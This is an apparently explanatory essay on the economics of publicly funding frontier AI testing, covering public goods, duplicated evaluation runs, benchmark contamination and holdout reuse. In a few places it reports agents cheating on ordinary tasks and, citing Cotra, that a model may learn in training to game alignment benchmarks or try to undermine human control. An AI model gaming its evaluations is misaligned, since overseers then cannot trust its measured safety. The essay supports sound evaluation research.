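# Should shared testing facilities for frontier AI be publicly funded? What the economics of public goods and infrastructure implies

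## What shared AI testing consists of, and the economics needed to judge it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models. People inside and outside the companies test them before and after release to learn what they can do, what harm they could help someone cause and how well their safeguards work. Researchers call such a test an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the term evaluation infrastructure for the resources behind a test: computing power, access to the model, test data, software that runs and scores the tests, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep these available. Evaluations also need expert staff and secure premises.

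Testers could share much of this, and governments already pay for some of it. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US testing centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's British counterpart has about eight times as much a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Whether governments should fund more, and which parts, is similar to the question of who should build and run roads, water mains and power grids, which economists have debated for decades. Their answers depend on the properties of each piece of infrastructure, and the parts of a testing system have quite different properties.

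### One model, from access agreement to result

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two months and agrees to let an outside body test it first. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the clearest account of what happens next. Staff at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote it before February 2025, while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute.

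The developer and the tester first agree on access to the model. Ordinary customers can send prompts and read the replies, under terms of service that usually forbid attacks on the safeguards. Safety testers need more. The British institute asks for a second version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, a way to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on a small set of examples. Its staff also want regular conversations with the developer's own testers. In the United States, the testing centre is part of NIST, the federal measurement agency. NIST (2026) describes agreements that give the centre access to models before and after release, keep shared results confidential, and waive the terms of service so that staff may legally try to trick a model past its safeguards.

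Release dates put testers under time pressure, so they should have their questions ready before the model arrives. The British institute also designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report in advance. Some questions call for a written answer, which graders mark against a rubric written by specialists in the field. Others are tasks, such as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden string of text. Testers often keep their questions from developers, because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, every question passes through them, so the institute wants a guarantee that the developer will not log its prompts.

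A harness is the software that sets up each task, gives the model its tools, passes messages to and from the model and records the result. The institute wrote its own, Inspect, and released it as open source. Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score because the model either finds the string or does not. The institute grades open answers with a second AI model, which it calibrates against scores from human experts.

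All this takes computing power, and the amount varies widely. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, needed about 20 hours of processor time for one study in Adan and colleagues' sample. A test needs far more if a frontier model works for hours on each of several hundred tasks, with repeats.

How long testing takes depends on staff time. The AI Security Institute planned its work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two examining the model by hand and developing new attacks. The most intensive tier can take several weeks. Outside specialists probe the model, and the work may include trials that compare people using the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

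Testing needs secure premises and systems because an unreleased model is a trade secret and the findings may amount to instructions for misuse. The institute gives each group of staff access only to what its role requires, keeps lists naming who may see what, and assigns code names to each main company and each test.

In the last step, the testers report the results to the developer before release, so that it can still fix problems, and may then publish them. They also store the scores, because a new score means little without older ones to compare it with. The British institute periodically reruns its tests on publicly available models to provide such comparisons. Stored results are therefore an input to later tests. Testers are much less certain to publish results than to store them. The US centre, for example, has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November 2026.

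### Who supplies the parts today

Developers supply the model, which only they can do, and run their own tests. The AI Security Institute contributes staff, tests and the Inspect harness, all funded by British taxpayers.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called CAISSI, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to voluntary agreements with developers and to unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026,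 while still CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). NIST itself writes guidelines for evaluators and, since July 2026, has offered a separate service that grades models on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Outside government, METR, a non-profit research group, writes long tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps). University groups run public leaderboards, such as Stanford's HELM, which rank models by their scores on common tests. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to developers, keeps private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). NIST lists METR, Scale and the think tank RAND among the partners that give the US centre private benchmarks and other data under agreements.

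A tester who lacks one part often cannot make up for it with more of another. Adan and colleagues describe a fetal ultrasound study that used scans from hospitals in five African countries. The computing ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware was no obstacle, yet no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The hospitals lacked specialist expertise, institutional capacity and a say in the design, and a grant for computing power would have supplied none of these.

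### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by two properties, following work by Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Richard Musgrave in 1959. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Bread is rival, so the amounts individuals consume add up to the total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X. Each person can consume the whole amount of a perfectly non-rival good, so xᵢ = X, and serving one more person costs nothing, though the first unit may have been very expensive to produce. A good is excludable if its supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay or whom the supplier does not admit.

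Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good. The examples here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a bottle of bathroom cleaner | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: national defence |

Both properties come in degrees. A cinema showing is non-rival until the seats run out, and a road is non-rival until it becomes congested. Excludability depends on technology and on choice. A broadcaster can leave its signal open or scramble it so that only subscribers can watch, and the programme is non-rival either way. The classification does not depend on who pays. A bed in a state hospital is a private good in this sense even if taxes cover the whole cost, because two patients cannot occupy it at once and the hospital can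 turn people away.

### Four ways infrastructure distorts a market

Public capital is the stock of long-lived productive assets that government owns, such as roads, water systems and airports. The literature on its economic effects identifies four features that make markets for infrastructure work differently from markets for bread. The list goes back to survey work by Jakob de Haan, Ward Romp and Jan-Egbert Sturm, versions of which include Romp and de Haan (2007) and de Haan, Romp and Sturm (2008), both in *Public Capital and Economic Growth*.

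The first case is a pure public good, which is both non-rival and non-excludable. Flood defences benefit each household whether or not it contributes, so nobody can charge for them house by house, and a private builder would struggle to recover the cost.

A market is a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Laying a second set of water pipes under the same street, for example, would nearly double the cost of the pipes and deliver no more water. Competition in such a market is wasteful, but a single private supplier can overcharge because its customers have no alternative.

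Network externalities are gains or losses to existing users when someone else joins a network. For example, each new telephone subscriber makes every other telephone a little more useful. When deciding whether to join, people consider only their own benefit, so a network can stay too small, or people can settle on a poor standard because everyone else already uses it.

The common-pool problem covers congestion and overuse. A driver who enters a crowded motorway considers his own delay but not the delay he adds for everyone behind him. Fishing crews overuse a fish stock for the same reason, but the damage may be permanent, unlike a traffic jam.

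A single asset can have several of these features, but rarely all to the same degree. The World Bank pointed out in 1994 that many infrastructure services are close to private goods. When one household uses a kilowatt-hour, nobody else can use it, and the company can cut off customers who don't pay. The main argument for public control of electricity is that the wires are a natural monopoly. Anyone who argues that AI testing resembles a power grid therefore has to say which feature they mean and which component has it.

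### Paying, owning, operating

Who pays for a facility, who owns it and who operates it are separate choices, though people often take "publicly funded" to settle all three. Much of the infrastructure behind American utilities other than water is privately owned and operated, as the utility scholar Janice Beecher notes, while public regulators guard against abuse of monopoly power and customers pay through their bills. Fuel taxes paid for most of the interstate highways, which the states own and maintain. The US Department of Energy owns nearly all of its national laboratories and hires universities and companies to run them.

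AI testing already has similar mixtures. For one project in Adan and colleagues' sample, Microsoft provided free cloud credits for eight high-end processors, and the South African company Lelapa AI did the testing on machines it did not own. In another, OpenAI gave free credits to a team measuring OpenAI's own models. Those credits solved a problem for the team but also left it dependent on a company whose products it was judging.

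Operating a test itself has two parts, deciding what to test and running the model. The international network of government institutes held a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, for which Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The lead institutes, from Singapore and the United Kingdom, ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the network's exercises. They found none for Canada either, so national income cannot be the whole explanation, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger part. Across their twelve African projects, groups that controlled the design of a test but not the resources never got beyond partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat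 a test as part of independence. Even so, a government can pay for a shared facility and still leave most of its users unable to investigate their own questions there.

### Why a market failure does not settle the matter

Each of the four features is a source of market failure, which means that buyers and sellers left to themselves will reach a result that could in principle be improved. This is a reason to consider public action, but whether a real government would bring about the improvement depends on facts outside the theory.

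Some of those facts concern what would happen without public funding. A public road may merely replace one that firms would have built themselves, and subsidised test questions may replace ones that METR or Scale would have written anyway. Other facts concern cost, since taxes have side effects and new construction can draw money away from maintaining what exists. Instead of building and running something itself, a government can also regulate or subsidise a private supplier, or require the companies that cause a risk to pay for examining it.

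Research on public capital suggests that theory alone is a poor basis for setting a budget. In 1989 David Aschauer estimated that 10 per cent more public capital in the United States would raise productivity by almost 4 per cent. Critics found the figure implausibly high and suspected that causation ran partly the other way, with richer places building more roads. By 2007 Romp and de Haan saw more agreement than before that public capital helps growth, though by less than some early studies had suggested. The benefit of building more also depends on how much already exists. John Fernald found in 1999 that American road-building had raised productivity strongly until about 1973. After that, with the highway system roughly complete, he could not rule out that an additional road added nothing to productivity.

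American legislators ran into the same difficulty in June 2026. A House committee was considering a bill to put the US testing centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Knowing that test results are non-rival is not enough to choose between those figures. An economist would also need to estimate what the extra testers would find, and what developers, companies and non-profits would have found without them.

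## Which parts of AI testing many can use at once, and why too little is supplied

A test result and the work that produced it are different kinds of good. Anyone can read a score that the AI Security Institute has published, but the staff time and processor hours that went into the test can't be used for another one.

| Component | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | No | No | Public good |
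| Open-source harness | No | No | Public good |
| Published test questions | Not at first, but exposure wears them out | No | Between a public good and a common-pool resource |
| Hidden test set | Not at first, but exposure wears it out | Yes | Club good |
| Secure premises | Only when full | Yes | Club good |
| Access to the model | Partly: each reply takes processor time | Yes | Between a club good and a private good |
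| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Staff time | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Producing a public good normally takes rival inputs, which can't fully serve two users at once. National defence needs soldiers, for example, and a soldier can't guard two borders at the same time. Processors for AI testing are rival too, so a grant for them buys a private good, and the public-good argument for the grant depends on what the testers do with them. Everyone gains information if the testers publish their results. If they report only to the developer, the public learns nothing but may still be somewhat safer, because a developer who fixes a dangerous flaw before release protects people who have never heard of the test.

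### How much testing is enough

A buyer of bread keeps buying until the next loaf is worth no more than its price, and if everyone does the same the total comes out right. This rule fails for a non-rival good because one unit serves all the users together. In 1954 Samuelson gave the condition that replaces it. The marginal benefit (MB) is what the next unit is worth to a user, and the efficient amount is the one at which the marginal benefits of all n users add up to the marginal cost (MC) of a unit:

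MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose five hospitals want to know how reliably an AI model answers medical questions. After G units of testing, each hospital values the next unit at 100 − 10G, so each unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs 50. A hospital deciding alone will pay for testing until the next unit is worth only 50 to it, which happens at G = 5. If any of the hospitals have paid for those 5 units and shared the results, none will pay for a sixth, so the group ends up with 5 units in total.

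Yet at that point another unit would cost 50 and be worth 50 to each hospital, or 250 to the group. Samuelson's condition gives 5 × (100 − 10G) = 50, so the efficient amount is 9 units. The four missing units would have brought the hospitals a net benefit of 400. This loss is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in units because the first units are the most valuable. With 5 units, the group already gets 1,625 of a possible 2,025 in net benefit.

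The condition holds only if raising the tax money does not itself harm the economy, as Bergstrom (1993) points out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*. If each pound of tax costs the economy an extra 20 pence, a unit of testing costs 60, and a rough correction lowers the efficient amount from 9 to 8.8. Finding out what testing is worth to each hospital would be harder for a government than making this correction. A hospital will understate its benefit if it expects a bill in proportion to the figure it gives, and exaggerate it if it expects taxpayers to cover everything.

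### The share that a test maker keeps

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply similar reasoning to a company or university that makes benchmarks. They write B for a benchmark's validity, roughly how well its scores still tell the best models apart. Investment I raises B at a cost C(I), and society gets a value V(B). Someone acting for society as a whole would invest until the value of a little more validity equalled its cost:

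V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private maker collects only a share α of the value, where α is between 0 and 1, and so stops at a different point:

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is now smaller at every level of investment, while the cost is the same. Under the usual assumptions that each further gain in validity is worth less than the last and each further unit of investment costs more, the private maker invests too little.

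In the hospital example, if one company tests on behalf of all five hospitals and keeps a share α of their combined benefit, it will supply 10 − 1/α units, so it supplies more when its share is larger.

| Share of the value the maker keeps (α) | Units supplied | Share of the attainable net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/5 | 5 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 8 | 99% |
| 1 | 9 | 100% |

A maker who keeps a fifth of the value behaves just like a hospital acting alone, and one who keeps half comes so close to the efficient amount that public funding would hardly be worthwhile. If the maker would keep only a tenth, nobody makes the test. Esposito and Zhang assume that this share, α, is below 1, but they do not measure it. They list its value, and whether it differs between fields of testing, among the open questions. Their data come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and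 evaluate AI. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks there earned a premium over their main job about 28 percentage points higher than that of people doing the easiest quarter. This is decent evidence that expert judgement is scarce, but it doesn't show how much of a test's value the maker keeps.

The paper also calls a benchmark non-rival and non-excludable once people use it as a public standard, but calls its validity depletable. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different things. Reading a benchmark's scores doesn't reduce its validity, but exposing its questions does. However, Esposito and Zhang want live questions kept secret, and a secret test set is excludable by design, which makes it a club good.

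The underinvestment result still holds, because it requires only that some of the value go to people other than the maker. But this makes it a weak argument for public money, since the same is true of almost any useful product, and governments do not fund them all. The case for funding AI testing in particular requires showing either that α is unusually low there or that the tests lost to underinvestment are unusually important.

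### Value that the buyers cannot pay for

The loss could be large, for a reason that has more to do with the customers than the seller. Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, defines infrastructure by how people use it. The resource is non-rival, at least up to a point, and people want it mainly as an input to a wide range of other things, including things that nobody sells. A road qualifies because most of its value comes from the trade, work and visits it makes possible, rather than the pleasure of driving.

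Test results fit this definition well. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles results from two years of the institute's own tests for governments, industry and the public. A company can use such results to decide which model to buy, a regulator to check a developer's assurances, and a researcher to study whether safeguards are improving and share the findings for free.

These users differ in what they can pay. The company might pay a good price, since choosing a better model saves it money. The regulator's work mostly benefits others, and the researcher earns nothing when readers use a free paper. Frischmann suggests ranking a resource's uses by what users would pay and again by their value to society. The two rankings roughly agree when people use the resource to make private goods, but when they make public goods, some of the uses most valuable to society may rank near the bottom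 by willingness to pay. A test maker that depends on sales will set prices and choose what to test according to what users would pay.

Better control over access doesn't solve this. A password would let the test maker charge everyone who reads the test, but the researcher's budget still wouldn't include the benefit to people who read her paper. In the α model, the amount customers would pay for a test may be far below V.

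The strength of this argument depends on how people use a particular result. Frischmann accepts that markets reflect demand well when a resource serves only to make private goods, and for that case he agrees with the economist Ronald Coase that governments should not subsidise access. This probably covers a test of which model writes the most effective advertisements, but it doesn't cover a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. His theory also mainly supports open access, which is compatible with either private or public supply. In *Commons and Growth* (2013), a review of Frischmann's later book, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected that the book relies almost entirely on demand-side failures, which causes problems when it is used to guide policy. Frischmann noted in 2005 that economists had done little to measure the value created by later uses, so for AI testing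 that value is a second unmeasured quantity, alongside α.

### Paying four times for the same run

Testing can be undersupplied even while several groups waste money repeating each other's runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of a company that hosts AI models and data, describes this happening with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that tests AI agents under common conditions. A laboratory pays to run the tests on its model, an academic group pays to reproduce part of the work, an auditor pays to test the versions it cares about, and a journalist pays to check the ranking. Most of these runs cover overlapping models and tests. The leaderboard's own sweep cost about $40,000, and an independent reproduction cost about $46,000.

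Testing teams repeat one another's work because they usually publish a single accuracy figure without the record of what the model did on each task. A figure of 57 per cent, for example, is enough to rank a model but gives the next team little it can reuse. Shared records in a common format would let that team spend its money on new tasks.

In the hospital example, if the five hospitals keep their results to themselves, each buys 5 units of testing. Together they pay 1,250 for 25 units, but each learns from only 5. If they shared results, they could buy 9 units for a total of 450, and each could learn from all 9. A grant that only increased every hospital's testing budget would add to the duplication.

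Some repetition is worth paying for. An auditor who relies on a laboratory's own run checks little, and errors do occur. In December 2025 the leaderboard's staff removed one test set-up after finding in their logs that answers had leaked into it. Repeated runs are also useful because AI agents are erratic. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, performance could fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Four runs of the same test would be useful evidence about reliability if the four payers pooled their records, and most of the waste arises because they don't. The article does not estimate the total waste, but it does estimate that using each expensive run twice would save more than every known method of shortening tests.

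Esposito and Zhang see similar duplication among companies that use AI, with each building its own system of human review because it does not trust public benchmarks. They call the combined cost enormous but give no figure. They also say that what one company learns from such reviews does not easily carry over to another. If so, sharing reviews would save less than sharing a standard benchmark.

### Lighthouses and free leaderboards

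Economists have underestimated private suppliers before. From John Stuart Mill to Samuelson, they used the lighthouse as the standard example of a service that only government could provide, because they thought no private owner could make passing ships pay. Ronald Coase checked this against British history in *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974). Of the 46 lighthouses in existence in 1820, private individuals had originally built 34 and Trinity House, an old mariners' corporation, had built 11, as Philanthropy Daily quotes him. Ships could not avoid paying because they had to stop at a port somewhere, where customs agents charged them a toll and passed on the money.

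In 1836 the government nationalised the lighthouses, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), and light dues on shipping continued to pay for them. Historians have argued since about how private the old system was. Block and Barnett, in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses* (2008), concede Elodie Bertrand's point that Coase overlooked the part of the cost borne by taxpayers, but they believe private firms could have managed anyway. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso, in *The lightship in economics* (2018), found a clearer case of private provision in a lightship at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, which made a profit without government help in collecting payments. The encyclopaedia entry *Lighthouses* concludes that the mix of public and private money varied over time.

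Private individuals were willing to build and run lighthouses, but most needed an official at the port to collect the toll. Similarly, a private AI tester can supply a public good if there is a point at which the beneficiaries have to pay, or if the tester has another reason to give the results away.

Several suppliers have such a reason. A developer gains if the field adopts its idea of what to measure, and a testing company gains a reputation. OpenAI has released benchmarks such as PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce published research, and a cheaper version for groups that can't afford the full one. METR built RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison. Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety recruited about a thousand contributors to write Humanity's Last Exam.

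The most substantial recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, covering topics such as help with chemical weapons and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the questions private and publishes the results under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The private questions are thus a club good, which the company uses to produce a public good, the published results. This is evidence against the claim that such results will not exist without public funding.

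Donors also fund testing. Transluce, a non-profit tester, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. A donor may care about what testing is worth to strangers, which the α model leaves out. But in 2025, 32 per cent of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, and Transluce might test both companies' models. The companies themselves gave nothing, and the gifts had no conditions attached. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the twelve testing organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share staff and advisers and depend on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Shared funders make testers less likely to examine things those funders would prefer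 they didn't, though this doesn't prove that any result is wrong.

### What private suppliers leave out, and whether public money would displace them

Since private supply exists, the case for public money depends on the gaps it leaves. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, says that industry favours tests that help sell products and academics favour specialised tasks that make good papers. Neither has much reason to test whether AI advice would escalate an international crisis, or whether a model could help keep an electricity grid running. Civil servants also know things about grids and supply chains that an outside tester would struggle to learn. IFP proposes that a federal office commission such tests from outside experts and publish the rankings. But the paper also says that a few committed people can launch an influential benchmark, which suggests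 that a lack of money is not always the obstacle.

Benchmarks can also be plentiful but unhelpful. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to companies that try to influence what a test includes. The more a score affects sales or regulation, the more a developer gains from steering the test towards its own strengths. It can do this without falsifying anything, by promoting questions that its model handles well and leaving out the rest. The market may then supply too many tests that favour particular developers, as well as too few independent ones.

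Basic research on measurement is probably the largest gap. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned in training to game them. More money for running today's tests would do little to close this gap. A better method would help every later tester, including the competitors of whoever paid for it, so α is likely to be low here.

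Whether public money would displace private money depends on how it is spent. Suppose a government taxes the five hospitals and uses the money to supply 4 units of the testing they already buy. The hospitals still stop at a total of 5, so they now buy only 1 unit themselves and the total does not rise. It rises only if the government supplies more than 5 units, and by then public money has replaced all the private spending. If the government instead pays 80 per cent of the cost of any unit a hospital orders, the hospital's price falls from 50 to 10. Each hospital is then willing to keep buying until G = 9, the efficient amount, and the hospitals still pay part of the cost.

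The arithmetic assumes that public and private tests are interchangeable. When they are, public provision can displace private provision. Candela and Geloso found, for example, that Trinity House crowded out private efforts to build lightships. But public and private work can also complement each other when they differ. In spring 2025, the AI Security Institute and Gray Swan (2025) held a month-long public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and about 62,000 succeeded. The institute did not have to build a rival platform to run it. However, a government that funded another public ranking of how often agents cheat would duplicate what Gray Swan already provides for free.

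## How hidden test questions wear out with use

Copying a hidden test set uses nothing up, but its value depends on no developer having fitted a model to the questions, and that value does run down with use. Each test run can expose the questions to people who train models. Even if the questions stay secret, each score gives the developer some information about them, which it can use to choose or adjust its next model. (Better models can also make a test too easy, but that would happen even if nobody had used the test before.)

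A hidden test is a club good, but it behaves like a common-pool resource among the users its keeper admits. They share its remaining secrecy, as licensed boats share a fishing ground, and a developer who uses some of it up bears only part of the loss. The keeper also can't make a leaked question secret again.

### Questions that reach the training data

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a real problem and changes the code, and the harness then runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers widely quoted their scores on it when releasing new models. It was never a hidden test, because the problem reports and human-written fixes were on the public web, where developers gather training data. It therefore shows how far contamination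 can go when nothing slows it down.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, looking for details that they could only have remembered. All three produced such details. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini gave the text of a fix with its line numbers. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from a published score.

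Faults in the tasks made the contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail this task, but a model that had memorised the original fix could pass. The faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the full set. A model that solved every other task but had memorised no fixes would therefore score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

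OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination. But it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks were broken. By then the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Replacing a worn-out test takes skilled work, and the replacement may not last long.

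Hidden questions can leak the same way, because a developer that runs its own model can log the prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, shows how much information developers can collect like this. Visitors type in a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers that serve their own models can collect every prompt those models receive. Others may have to request a 20 per cent share. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

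To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the site. Gains on other kinds of task were limited. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would react. This is a fair objection to the claim about the Arena ranking, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on questions from the same source as a test can raise the score far more than it improves the model.

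### What a score gives away

A developer can also get an inflated score without seeing a single question. Suppose it has 30 variants of a model, each of which would correctly answer exactly half of all the questions of a certain kind. It runs every variant on the same 500 hidden questions. Luck alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points.

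The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.24 points, the best variant will therefore score about 2.04 × 2.24 = 4.6 points too high, and a developer who publishes only that score will report 54.6 per cent for a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement falls by half, to 2.3 points.

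The damage is greater when the developer uses earlier scores to build its next entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on tests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sheets of random answers, throws away those that score below half and takes a majority vote of the rest. Each remaining sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the false gain grows like √(k/n), while picking the best single sheet gains only about √(log k / n). For 500 questions, a rough calculation gives these gains:

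| Submissions | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.6 points | about 5 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | about 10 points |
| 500 | 6.8 points | about 21 points |

After 500 submissions, someone who knows nothing about the subject can score about 71 per cent on this test, but would still score 50 per cent on a new one. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the changes that raised its score is doing a slower version of the same thing.

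### Rationing the information

Statisticians call a hidden test set a holdout, and they have found ways to make one last longer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sits between the user and the holdout. The user first estimates a model's score without the hidden questions, for example from practice questions of the same kind. The program compares this estimate with the model's score on the hidden questions. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the user's estimate, so the user learns only that it was close. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

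The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the truth, even if the user designs each model after studying all the previous answers. The number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. It grows faster with the number of failed checks allowed, roughly as the square root of that number when it is large. The researchers tested the method on pure noise, where no model could truly do better than 50 per cent. Reusing an ordinary holdout produced a reported accuracy of over 63 per cent. The new method prevented this overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to 4 points. The experiment also used less strict settings than the proof requires.

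The Ladder is simpler and suits a public ranking. It stores a competitor's best score so far and posts a new one only if it is higher by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A competitor can improve by a full margin only a limited number of times, which limits how much the scores can reveal. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n hidden test questions, the gap between the posted score and the competitor's true best is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the competitor uses. On real data from a photo-rating competition with 1,785 scored submissions, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as ordinary scoring.

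With this protection, competitors don't learn about small improvements or how badly a failed idea did. The Ladder mainly stops the error from growing towards the right-hand column of the table, and doesn't remove the luck of the best of 30. To remove that luck, the keeper has to score the chosen model once more on fresh questions, as the competition company Kaggle does when it ranks the final entries on held-back data.

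Both guarantees are weak for small tests. At n = 500, the cube root of 1/n alone is about 13 points, and the logarithm and constants make the bound larger. Even if nobody uses earlier scores to adjust later submissions, a standard bound requires about 1,400 questions to be 95 per cent sure that all 30 scores are within 5 points of the truth. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually smaller. Still, a keeper with a few hundred expensive questions will depend more on limiting the number of scores than on sophisticated methods of releasing them.

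### Twenty-seven entries before one release

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and published scores only for the models they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, 10 from Google over three months, and none from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that any developer could submit variants, as far as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

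The two sides disagree widely about how much this inflated the scores. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points on the Arena scale from 10 variants. In another, they report about 50 points from 20 variants, and the two results can't both describe the same conditions. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

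In a small experiment, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is right, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The ranges were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high at that stage. This is well below the larger simulated figures but would be enough to overtake several rivals.

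LMArena's better argument is that new votes after a model's release gradually reduce the effect of luck on its score. It also planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A fixed set of 500 hidden questions provides no new evidence of this kind, so the same practice would do more lasting harm there. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but LMArena doesn't deny the paper's main factual claim, that some developers tested many variants and published few.

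### Secret questions, open procedures

Esposito and Zhang, whose model of underinvestment appeared earlier, also ask what the keeper of a test should publish. They describe how its validity B changes from one period to the next:

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A

Here δ is the share of validity lost and A is the amount renewed. Publishing the live questions raises δ, because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedures, such as who governs the test and how the keeper recruits experts and checks for contamination, raises A by making the keeper more accountable. They conclude that the keeper should protect the questions and publish everything else.

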